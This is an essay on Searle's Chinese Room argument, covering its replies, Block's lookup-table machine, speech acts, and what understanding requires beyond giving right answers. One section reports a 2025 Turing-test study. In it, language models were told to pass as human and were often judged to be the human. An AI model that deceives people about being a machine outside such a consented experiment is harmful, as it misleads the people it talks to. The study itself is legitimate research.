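# Searle's Chinese Room: Understanding Language, Acting on It, and Recognising Deception

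## The Chinese Room and the terms of the dispute

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) about whether a computer can understand language just by running a program. A person who knows no Chinese, whom commentators call the operator, sits in a closed room and follows written rules for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. People outside take the answers for a native speaker's, but the operator understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not by itself enough for understanding.

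Searle set out the Chinese Room argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published it with 27 commentaries. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

The idea of a person standing in for a computer predates Searle. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in English for a person to carry out by hand. That person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols going in and out are chess moves. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Searle used the idea to challenge a specific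 claim about one family of programs.

### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how human beings understand. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, because a psychologist who writes a hypothesis as a program has to make it precise enough to test. Searle had no objection to weak AI. Neither label describes how capable a machine is. Someone could think that a program will one day outperform people at every task and still accept only weak AI, as long as they denied that the program understood anything.

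As proponents of strong AI, Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, who wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. The programs he chose to discuss, though, came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, and Searle conceded in a note that Schank was not himself committed to the claims under attack. Schank's position was rather ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1978 that his program understood stories, but he used "understand" in a technical sense, meaning to build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. By 2015 he held that no computer can understand what someone tells it. Schank is therefore an awkward representative of strong AI, but his programs are still a good test case because they did something that looks very much like understanding.

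### The burnt hamburger

People routinely answer questions about things a story never states. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say that he presumably did not. In a second version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying. Now the answer is yes, although neither version mentions him eating.

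Schank's group tried to give a computer the missing knowledge in the form of scripts, which are stored sequences of the events that ordinarily occur in a familiar situation. In a restaurant script, a customer enters, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Their program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) matched the sentences of a story to steps in the script and filled in the steps between. Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) includes a session about a customer called John who orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. The story does not mention eating, but SAM answered "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed it. Asked what happened when the hostess gave John a menu, SAM printed the part of the causal chain from that event to the next one in the story: John read the menu, the waiter saw him at the table,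 and the waiter went over.

SAM could also process a story about a burnt hamburger. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of course slides from the University of Pittsburgh, reproduces a run in which John asks for a hot dog, hears that there are none, asks for a hamburger instead, and leaves when it comes burnt. SAM's output explained that he did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and added that he did not pay because he was angry. Searle was therefore not exaggerating what such programs could do, at least for stories set in restaurants.

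These programs did much less well outside the script. A related program, FRUMP, processed a headline about a pope's death shaking the Western hemisphere and produced a summary that reported an earthquake. In one of Lehnert's harder cases, a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor on his way from the kitchen, and John eats it anyway. Asked why, a human reader will guess that John did not know it had been dropped. Lehnert put this among the answers that call for knowledge from outside the script, and she described the general problem of constructing such explanations as far from resolved. The example matters later because the reader has to work out what a character does not know, and recognising a deception requires the same kind of reasoning.

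Searle asked whether the program would understand anything even if it performed perfectly, so his argument does not depend on such failures. For the same reason, he thought the details of Schank's work did not matter to the argument, which he meant to apply equally to ELIZA and SHRDLU, two other well-known language programs of the time, and to any computer simulation of human mental life.

### Inside the room

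Searle suggested testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked the way the theory says all minds do. So he imagined himself in the computer's place as the operator, a native English speaker who knows no Chinese and is not confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

He first receives a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. He understands the rules, but they identify the Chinese symbols by shape alone. He then receives a third batch, with English instructions for relating its symbols to the first two batches and for choosing which shapes to hand back in response to those he is given.

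Without the operator knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. The correspondence with SAM is deliberate. If the first batch is a restaurant script in Chinese and the second is the story of the burnt hamburger, one string in the third might be the question of whether the man ate it. The operator finds the string's shapes in his rules, follows the steps and copies out the shapes they lead to. A Chinese reader outside sees a sensible reply, that the man did not eat the hamburger, but the operator does not know that he was given a question or what it was about. Searle then supposes that the operator gets so quick with the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell the answers from a native speaker's.

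The experiment has a second half that many retellings leave out, including a short summary Searle wrote in 1999. The same people also give the operator stories and questions in English, and he answers those too. His English answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's because he is one. To someone reading them outside the room, the Chinese and English answers are equally good.

In both halves of this comparison, the same operator gives equally good answers, but he knows what the English sentences mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. If that is right, the difference between understanding and not understanding need not show up in the answers. The comparison also lets Searle avoid defining understanding, because he can point to whatever the operator has for the English stories and lacks for the Chinese ones. A critic who complains that the word is vague still has to address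 that contrast.

A defender of strong AI can still reply that understanding English is also a matter of manipulating symbols by rule, only more of it. Searle found this incredible but acknowledged that he had not demonstrated it to be false. He took the Chinese case to establish that a program is not sufficient for understanding, and critics have attacked both the premises of that argument and the inference he drew from them.

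### The vocabulary

In this debate, syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by their shape alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. A logician who builds an artificial language first specifies the symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and has to supply an interpretation separately. Searle thought computers are like the language without its interpretation. On his view, a computer given "2 plus 2 equals?" will type "4", but nothing in the machine connects that mark with the number four.

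Intentionality is the property of being about something. For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather. On Searle's definition, a general anxiety lacks intentionality because it isn't about anything. Philosophers who follow him distinguish original intentionality, which a state has by itself, from derived intentionality, which a thing has only because someone interprets it, as with the word "hamburger" on a menu. When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, Searle took them to be speaking metaphorically, extending their own purposes to their tools. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputes the distinction between original and derived intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that all intentionality, including that of humans, is derived.

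Intentionality is easily confused with intention, and the difference matters when discussing speakers and liars. An intention is an aim or plan to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality describes intentions as specific states with a distinctive role in bringing about action, whereas beliefs, hopes, love and hatred also have intentionality. The man in the restaurant believes that his hamburger is burnt, is angry about it, and intends to leave without paying. All three states have intentionality because they are about something, but only the last is an intention.

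The operator also has intentions, but they are about following the rules and copying the right shape. On Searle's account, he has no mental state about the hamburger, so he cannot intend to tell anyone that the man left it uneaten.

The Turing test comes from Turing's 1950 proposal that people should grant that a computer is intelligent if it can pass for a human in typed conversation. Searle stipulates that the operator in the room passes such a test in Chinese, so if the operator understands no Chinese, passing does not prove understanding.

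Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A doorstop is anything that holds a door open, whatever its material, and functionalists think of pain or belief the same way. On the computational version of the theory, the relevant role is in processing information, so a computer running the right program would have the mental state. Searle denies this.

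### What Searle grants

Searle thought that a machine could obviously think, since human beings are machines that think. He thought an artefact could too, if its makers duplicated the causes that produce thought in a brain. He regarded it as an empirical question whether a different chemistry, in Martians for example, could also produce thought, just as it is an empirical question whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. He even accepted that a digital computer can think, in the undemanding sense that a brain can also be described as a computer running a program, and brains think. He rejected the narrower claim that something could understand *solely* by virtue of running the right program.

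Searle also granted that understanding comes in degrees. He wrote that he understood stories in English, French ones less well, German ones even less well, and Chinese ones not at all. His argument needs only the clear cases at either end, and he held that the programmed computer's understanding was zero, not partial. The operator can report from his own experience that he understands no Chinese, but the claim that the computer understands none is an inference. It depends on the further claim that the computer has nothing the operator lacks, and a reader can accept the operator's report and still doubt the inference.

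This set-up raises three questions. The first is whether behaviour shows understanding, if the operator's Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. The second is whether understanding requires action. The operator can give the right reply about a burnt hamburger, yet no Chinese sentence has ever led him to do anything except look up the next shape. The third is whether anyone who can recognise deception can also deceive. Searle remarks that in the room he can "fool native Chinese speakers", though the operator does not know that he is answering anybody. To see through a lie, a person has to grasp what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the hearer to believe. The thought experiment does not settle whether anyone who grasps both could also tell the lie.

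## Why right answers may not show understanding

Searle attacked strong AI with two arguments, and the Chinese Room supports a different premise in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrower one, from 1980, in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
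3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first line only states what strong AI claims, so the thought experiment has to support the second. If *anything* that runs the program must understand Chinese, a single exception refutes the claim, and Searle offers himself as the exception. He also lets his opponents choose the program, so nobody can say he picked the wrong one. Giving them that choice assumes that a person could work through any program by hand, which the philosopher Mark Sprevak has questioned.

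Some defenders of AI have given up the claim refuted by the three-line argument. Herbert Simon, whom Searle had cited as a proponent of strong AI, and his colleague Eisenstadt wrote in 2002 that Searle had refuted the thesis that a program which passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. But they held that his argument did not count against the thesis that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. A single counterexample cannot refute this weaker thesis, so Searle has to rely on his claim that the computer has nothing the operator lacks.

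The other argument, from Searle's 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, concerns syntax and semantics in general:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Here the room supports the third premise, since the operator has all the syntax but, on Searle's account, none of the semantics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle later called his premises axioms and added another, that brains cause minds. He concluded that any other system capable of causing a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. If this argument is sound, it applies to much more than Schank's programs, and psychologists who explain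 human thought as computation are also wrong.

### What behaviour can prove

One objection to Searle, known as the other minds reply, is that our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is what they say and do, so anyone who credits them with understanding on that evidence should also credit a computer that does equally well on the same tests.

Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. He wrote that the issue is not how he knows that other people have cognitive states, but what he attributes to them when he says that they do. He argued that this cannot be just computation and its output, because the room has both without understanding. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash, but having measles is not the same as having a rash, since a child with painted spots is not ill.

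Searle is right to distinguish understanding from behaviour, but the distinction supports his argument less than he supposed. It does not by itself justify ignoring behavioural evidence when a machine produces it. Searle himself concedes that if nobody could tell a robot's behaviour from a person's, it would be rational, even "irresistible", to attribute intentionality to the robot, so long as nobody knew anything more about it. He would withdraw that attribution on learning that the robot ran on a formal program. He therefore treats behaviour as evidence that knowledge of the mechanism can override. A reader who does not already accept his argument about syntax will want to know why learning about the program should override that evidence.

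Critics argue that if extraterrestrials arrived who could talk as people do, humans would presumably credit them with understanding before examining what they had in place of brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a problem about evolution. Natural selection works on behaviour, so if a creature that merely processed symbols could behave in every circumstance exactly like one that understood them, selection could not favour the one that understood, and it would be unclear why understanding ever evolved. This problem seems less serious than it looks, because a feature can contribute to how one mechanism works even if another mechanism works without it, just as birds need wings to fly although balloons do not. Searle could say that brains came to produce intelligent behaviour through understanding, and allow that something else might produce it differently.

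### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gave another case of right answers without understanding. Unlike Searle's, it has no person inside to distract the reader. Block wanted to test the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

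Block's machine takes its replies from a store of recorded conversations. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less is enormous but finite, because letters and time are limited. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible, and records them on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the full hour. Block suggests that the programmers might make the replies convincing by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

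This machine can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because some programmer thought of every clever remark beforehand. Block compares it with a man who plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who learns his method will stop counting them as evidence that he is brilliant.

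Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, works out how large even a modest table would be. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, a conversation of 100 words, which takes less than a minute to speak, has 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, possible forms. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10<sup>100</sup> strings would remain, still far more than the number of atoms.

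Nobody will ever build Block's table, but he needed it only to be possible in principle, because his opponents were defining intelligence, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. Hanoch Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005). He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, Block has not described a case of faultless behaviour without thought.

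If Block is right about his machine, though, two systems can give equally good answers while only one of them thinks, and the difference lies in how they arrive at the answers. This does not show that programs cannot understand, as Block himself said. He imagined Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking up stored conversations, do not count as intelligence. He expected that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will do it by giving it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own however much their parents did to produce it.

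Block's table is a counterexample only to behaviourism, the view that acting intelligently is enough. Searle needs a stronger result because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he aimed the room at functionalism too. To refute functionalism, he has to show that *no* internal organisation would make a program understand.

The table would be impossibly large, so any real rulebook that could keep up a conversation would have to work quite differently. Choi gives the example of arithmetic. A Chinese speaker can ask the room for 7,823 plus 4,567, or any other sum, and no finite book can list every sum, so the book must contain rules for adding. On Choi's definition, a system of fixed size *knows* a subject if it can answer an ever-growing range of questions about it. Choi concludes that syntax is sufficient for semantics in any domain where someone can specify which answers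 are correct.

Searle could reply that he granted from the start that the answers were correct. The operator might follow the rules for addition on Chinese numerals for years without discovering that he was adding, just as the person working Turing's paper chess machine need not know that the game is chess. Choi leaves the questions of understanding and where intentionality comes from to a separate treatment. The definition captures an important difference between a rulebook and a table, but it does not show that Searle's missing element is the ability to generalise to new questions.

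### From the man to the whole room

Supporters of the systems reply reject an assumption made so far, that there is no understanding of Chinese in the room if the operator understands none. They see the operator as only one part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, his scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. They hold that the whole system understands Chinese, and that asking the operator whether he understands it is like asking a computer's central processor.

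Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the ledger and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The man can then work outdoors, without the room, and every part of the system is inside him. He still doesn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, since it is only a part of the man. He was somewhat embarrassed to answer the systems reply at all, because he found it hard to imagine how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could think that a man who knows no Chinese might understand it in conjunction with some bits of paper.

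Philosophers who believe that a notebook can literally be part of someone's mind have a reason to side with Searle. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, who uses a notebook to make up for his failing memory. If Otto can extend his memory by moving information into a notebook, then someone who memorises a notebook's contents should gain whatever abilities he and the notebook had together. The man who memorises the Chinese Room's rules can converse fluently in Chinese but, as far as he can tell, still doesn't understand it.

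Jack Copeland thinks Searle's reasoning is fallacious all the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his 2002 paper, the original argument infers that the system does not understand Chinese because the man, who is part of it, does not. By that reasoning a brain could not understand English, since none of its neurons does. Once the man memorises the rules, he contains the system, and Searle infers that no part of him understands Chinese because he does not. That does not follow either. Copeland suggests that modules in people's brains solve tensor equations when they catch a cricket ball, though most cricketers could not say what a tensor equation is. Something inside the man might likewise understand Chinese even though he does not.

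Searle had considered a version of this in his 1980 article. He imagined that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. The English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one, Searle wrote, knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and whether that test is adequate is part of the dispute. He added that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because it can also be described as processing information.

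Each side accuses the other of assuming what it ought to prove, and both have a point. Searle says the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles, which is what his critics deny. Their only evidence that the whole system understands is its answers, which Searle says prove nothing. But Searle has more to prove, because he set out to establish that running a program could never be enough for understanding. If it is possible that the system understands, his proof is incomplete, so his critics do not have to show that it does. Searle's stomach objection is weaker, since a functionalist who thinks that understanding requires a particular and very complex organisation has no reason to expect digestion to have it.

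Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, defended Searle in two papers. He took the question to be whether the program itself understands, and he thought the argument certainly worked against the systems reply. In later work he argued that such systems lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding something. If understanding is partly a feeling, it is hard to see how a man and a ledger could jointly have it. But the argument then depends on a link between understanding and consciousness that the 1980 thought experiment does not establish, so it gives no reason to reject the view that a system could understand a sentence without feeling anything.

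### A speaker who is not Searle

Defenders of the virtual mind reply hold that running a program might create a new agent, distinct from both the operator and the system as a whole. This lets them avoid saying that the man, the paper and the ledger jointly understand anything. They compare the new agent to a character in a video game. One character may be clever and speak Chinese while another on the same console is stupid and speaks only English, and neither description is true of the console.

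Schank's programs answered questions only about other people, but a system that could pass a demanding Turing test would also have to answer questions about itself. The philosopher David Cole bases an argument on such questions. Suppose someone outside the room asks, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What do you think of Mao?" The answers would not describe Searle, and nothing he believes, wants or remembers would affect them. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, with beliefs and desires that come from the program and its database. In that case, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant to whether the questions are understood.

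Cole adds a case in which one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The two sets of answers reflect different memories and opinions, and the speaker in each language denies knowing the other language. No single mind could fit both descriptions, so neither the operator nor the whole system can be the one that understands. Cole and Block both apply this idea to the man who has memorised the rules. They think he would be more like a case of multiple personality than like one person with a peculiar skill. When the English speaker says he understands no Chinese, he is reporting only on himself, and he has no authority on what the Chinese speaker understands.

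Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, finds it very hard to believe that what a person does in carrying out the program could be associated with a disembodied understanding that never touches that person's own consciousness. He imagines a version in which the whole population of India carries out the program. Harnad was more scornful and dismissed virtual minds as a resort to metaphysics. An earlier thought experiment of Cole's offers a reply to Penrose. Cole supposes that each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that their activity added up to someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. The participants' sense that nothing is happening beyond their own small tasks is therefore poor evidence about whether the whole system understands.

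Cole undermines Searle's evidence that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but he offers no evidence that somebody does. He shows only whose understanding it would be if there were any. Block's lookup table would also give Aunt Bertha's height and breakfast, not its programmers', yet hardly anyone will think it has a mind. Answers that consistently fit one character are therefore not enough to show that there is a mind behind them.

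### Magnets and cakes

Without the operator's testimony, Searle has to rely on how absurd it sounds to say that anything else in the room understands. Block objected in his 1980 commentary that the argument depends on intuitions that certain entities do not think. He argued that such intuitions can be wrong, and that people might have to revise their concept of understanding if certain machines turned out to belong to the same natural kind as humans. In his commentary, Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that leads the reader to a judgement without properly arguing for it.

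Dennett later argued that the problem is speed. A person working through the rules by hand would take far too long over every answer, and he holds that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to look after itself is not practically intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and thinks that extreme slowness does not rule out thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him, arguing that if extraterrestrials processed information a thousand times faster than humans do, this would not show that humans fail to understand their own languages. The room's slowness may well explain why readers judge it as they do, but speed is much less convincing as a condition on understanding.

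The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar complaint in 1990, in a piece published alongside an article of Searle's. In their "luminous room", someone waves a magnet. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. No light appears, so the person concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains that a hand moves the magnet too slowly to produce waves in the range that people can see. In the same way, someone who slows computation down to the pace of a person working by hand may fail to recognise understanding when it is there.

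The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, since they think the brain works as a network of many simple units in parallel and not by applying rules to symbols. But they objected to settling the matter by inspection when so little is known about how meaning arises. Searle responded by replacing the room with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a small part of the instructions, and said it was just as obvious that neither the individuals nor the whole group understood Chinese. This reply only repeats the appeal to what is obvious, and Copeland found the fallacy of moving from part to whole "even more glaring" in the gymnasium.

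The luminous room analogy gives a reason to distrust the judgement that there is no understanding in the Chinese Room, but not a reason to think that there is some. Physicists have Maxwell's theory, which predicts invisible electromagnetic waves, and instruments that detect them. Nobody has a comparably well-established theory of meaning, or an instrument that detects unrecognised understanding.

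A few critics also distrust the operator's own judgement that he doesn't understand. The philosopher Larry Hauser points out that it may seem quite obvious to Searle that he understands nothing, yet he could still be wrong. This is logically true, but it probably goes too far. A man who cannot say whether a string of symbols is about hamburgers or the weather lacks what people ordinarily mean by understanding, whatever may be going on in him without his knowledge.

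Chalmers parodied the 1984 argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is plainly false, and the mistake is that the argument starts with a recipe on paper and ends with somebody baking. The word "program" allows the same mistake. Dennett remarks that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. When a program runs on a computer, it is an enormously complicated system of physical causes and effects, and "syntax" is only one way of describing it. So the premise that programs are purely formal is true of the written program, but it is far from obvious that it holds for the running machine.

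Searle's 1980 article suggests an answer. He accepted that a running program has causal powers, but argued that the only one it has *as a program* is the power to produce its own next step. Any others come from the particular machine, and the same program could always be run on something without them, such as water pipes. Cakes may even illustrate his point, because a recipe specifies ingredients as well as steps, and someone who follows all the steps with cement in place of flour will not get a cake.

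Chalmers says that some properties depend only on how a system is organised, so anything with the same organisation has them too. Crumbliness is not one of them, but he thinks mental properties are. Searle thinks mental properties depend on the causal powers of brains, or of something equivalent. The parody exposes a gap in the 1984 argument, but it does not settle whether Chalmers or Searle is right about understanding.

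In the 1990s Searle also argued that computation is not an intrinsic feature of anything, because an observer can assign a computational interpretation to any object. For example, he claimed that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules matches the word processor WordStar. Chalmers and Block replied that a matching pattern is not enough. To run a program, an object must also be such that it would have gone into other states if its input had been different, and walls do not meet that condition. This seems a good reply because it makes the program that a computer is running a fact about the computer, but a further argument is needed to show that understanding could follow from that fact.

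### Machines that pass

In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because a program able to pass the Turing test was so far beyond the technology of the time as to be science fiction. Such a program is no longer science fiction. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of the test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

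The researchers tested two large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast quantities of it: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In some games they gave the model only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, the rule-based program from the 1960s.

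| Machine | Persona | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators who could not tell the difference would have picked the machine as the human half the time. Both the students and the Prolific participants picked GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincingly human than the real people. In earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

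Later work has qualified the result but not overturned it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a replication that extended the games to fifteen minutes. Both models tested still passed the 50 per cent mark, but by a narrower margin. The paper also argues that none of the tests it reviews followed Turing's original instructions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which summarises the results to date, still gives GPT-4.5's score as the highest. It notes that all the tests have used only text, with strangers as judges and conversations of a few minutes. It also reports that experienced judges and those familiar with language models are better at spotting the machine. Jones and Bergen, however, found no effect of familiarity that held in both of their groups.

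Right answers played little part in these tests. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's style, such as a typo. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness did not know something. The persona instructions told the model that it lacked expansive knowledge of the world and should not pretend otherwise, and an encyclopaedic answer might well have given it away. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence.

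ELIZA looks for keywords such as "father" and returns stock phrases. In 1981, Block cited its success as a reason not to define intelligence by what human judges will accept, since they are so easily fooled. In the 2025 experiment, interrogators picked ELIZA over a real person as the human in nearly a quarter of its games. GPT-4o without a persona did no better, although it can do far more. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. A verdict of "human" therefore depends on what the judge expects of machines as well as on what the machine can do.

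Much of what Searle asked his readers to imagine is now real, at least in short conversations. But his argument already assumed that a machine could behave this way, so GPT-4.5's success gives him no reason to change his conclusion. It is a bigger problem for those who accept the other minds reply, who must either credit the model with understanding or name a test that it still fails. Asking the model whether it understands does not help, because its answer comes from the same process whose understanding is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes exchanges from 2024 in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words and then, when the questions turned to Searle, that it did not truly understand meaning.

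Block looks at how the machine produces its answers. No machine could store a lookup table of conversations, so GPT-4.5 cannot be one, and his reason for denying that such a table thinks does not apply to it. Whether GPT-4.5's actual organisation amounts to understanding depends partly on what researchers find when they examine the internal workings of such models. Searle's defenders can reply that the researchers will find only more syntax, however rich that organisation proves to be.

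## Understanding what is said and acting on it

The judges in a Turing test see only what a machine types, but someone who understands a sentence can usually do more than reply to it. Suppose that the man who has memorised Searle's rules is at his desk on the fourth floor when a colleague hands him a note in Chinese that says "The building is on fire." He works through the rules in his head and writes a fitting answer in good Chinese: "Thank you. I'll take the stairs." She reads it and runs on to the next office, but he stays at his desk because he doesn't know that the note was about a fire.

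### From the note to the stairs

A competent reader of a note like this normally understands it, believes it, works out what follows (she is in danger and should not take the lift) and leaves. Each of the last three steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. After three false alarms in a month, she may understand the note but not believe it. If the note gives only a street address, a visitor may believe it without realising that she is in that building. And someone who has understood the note, believed it and worked out what follows may still stay because she is frozen with fear or looking for her cat.

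The man fails at the first step, understanding the note, so he gets nothing from it to believe, reason about or act on. His other abilities are intact. If he smells smoke, he will believe that the building is on fire, work out in English what to do, and leave by the stairs as quickly as anyone else.

The fact that the man stays at his desk does not by itself show that he has not understood the note, since the visitor understands it and stays too. The visitor will leave if someone tells her the address, and the sceptic will leave if someone convinces her that this is not a drill. But the man would still write his thanks and stay even if he were more trusting, more afraid of fire or quicker at drawing conclusions, and he will leave only if someone tells him what the note means.

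His written reply is harder to dismiss as evidence of understanding. It mentions a sensible way out, and if the colleague asked in Chinese about the lift, the rules would produce good advice not to use it. Something in the procedure corresponds to drawing consequences, although the man draws none. A supporter of the systems reply could say that the system has understood the note but cannot control the man's legs. If Cole is right that the rules might create a separate Chinese speaker, that speaker can use the man's hand to write but cannot otherwise move his body. The man's sitting still would then be no more evidence that the Chinese speaker does not understand than a paralysed woman's sitting still is evidence that she does not.

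In his review of the essay collection *Views into the Chinese Room* (2002), William Rapaport reports the philosopher Georges Rey's objection that Searle gives his man too little to memorise, since the rules amount to a conversation manual. Rey holds that a real account of understanding would relate the Chinese characters to the programs behind a speaker's other mental processes and attitudes as well as to one another. In such a program, the character for fire would connect with something that worked like fear and something that worked like a plan to get out. This is a fair complaint about Searle's example but a weaker one about his argument, because he lets his opponents add any rules they like and expects the man to follow the new ones as blindly as the old.

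### Warnings that people ignore

J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded the study of speech acts, distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something from what she does *by* saying it. The colleague warns people in saying that the building is on fire, and she may alarm them or get them to leave by saying it. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin held that a speaker has not warned anyone unless she secures "uptake", meaning that the hearer hears the words and takes them in the right sense.

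Recognising what a speaker is doing with their words takes more than knowing the language. In an example from Donald Davidson's essay *Communication and Convention*, an actor is playing a scene about a fire when a real one breaks out in the theatre. He shouts "Fire!" and adds that he means it, and the audience admires his performance. They know what every word means, but they do not realise that he is warning them.

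Searle adopted Austin's distinction in *Speech Acts* (1969), eleven years before the Chinese Room. He held that the only effect such an act requires is that the hearer understands the utterance. Whatever the hearer then believes, feels or does is a further effect. He remarked that warnings are not necessarily attempts to get the hearer to take evasive action. For example, a smoker who reads and understands the warning on a cigarette packet, then lights up, has still been warned.

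By this standard, the colleague has only tried to warn the man at the desk. If she had handed the same note to a Chinese speaker who shrugged and carried on working, she would have warned him, and staying would be his own fault. The two cases look alike from the corridor, except that the man who didn't understand the note gave her a more reassuring answer than a shrug.

If people can understand a warning and ignore it, then understanding a sentence does not require acting on it. Understanding may still be connected with action more generally. A person can ignore one warning, or most of them, but it is much harder to imagine someone who understands everything he is told and whose behaviour never depends on any of it, unless something is stopping him.

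### Understanding that does not show

Such explanations exist, and they give cases that are the reverse of the room, where someone understands Chinese but shows no sign of it. Consider a spy who has hidden for years that she knows Chinese. A suspicious officer says in Chinese, within her hearing, that the building is on fire, and watches her face. She turns a page of her newspaper. She has to understand Chinese to control her reaction, because she must know which remarks would give her away. If the officer gave the same sentence to the man in the room, who only follows rules, he would get a fluent reply. Judging by responses alone, the officer would wrongly conclude that the man understands Chinese and the spy does not.

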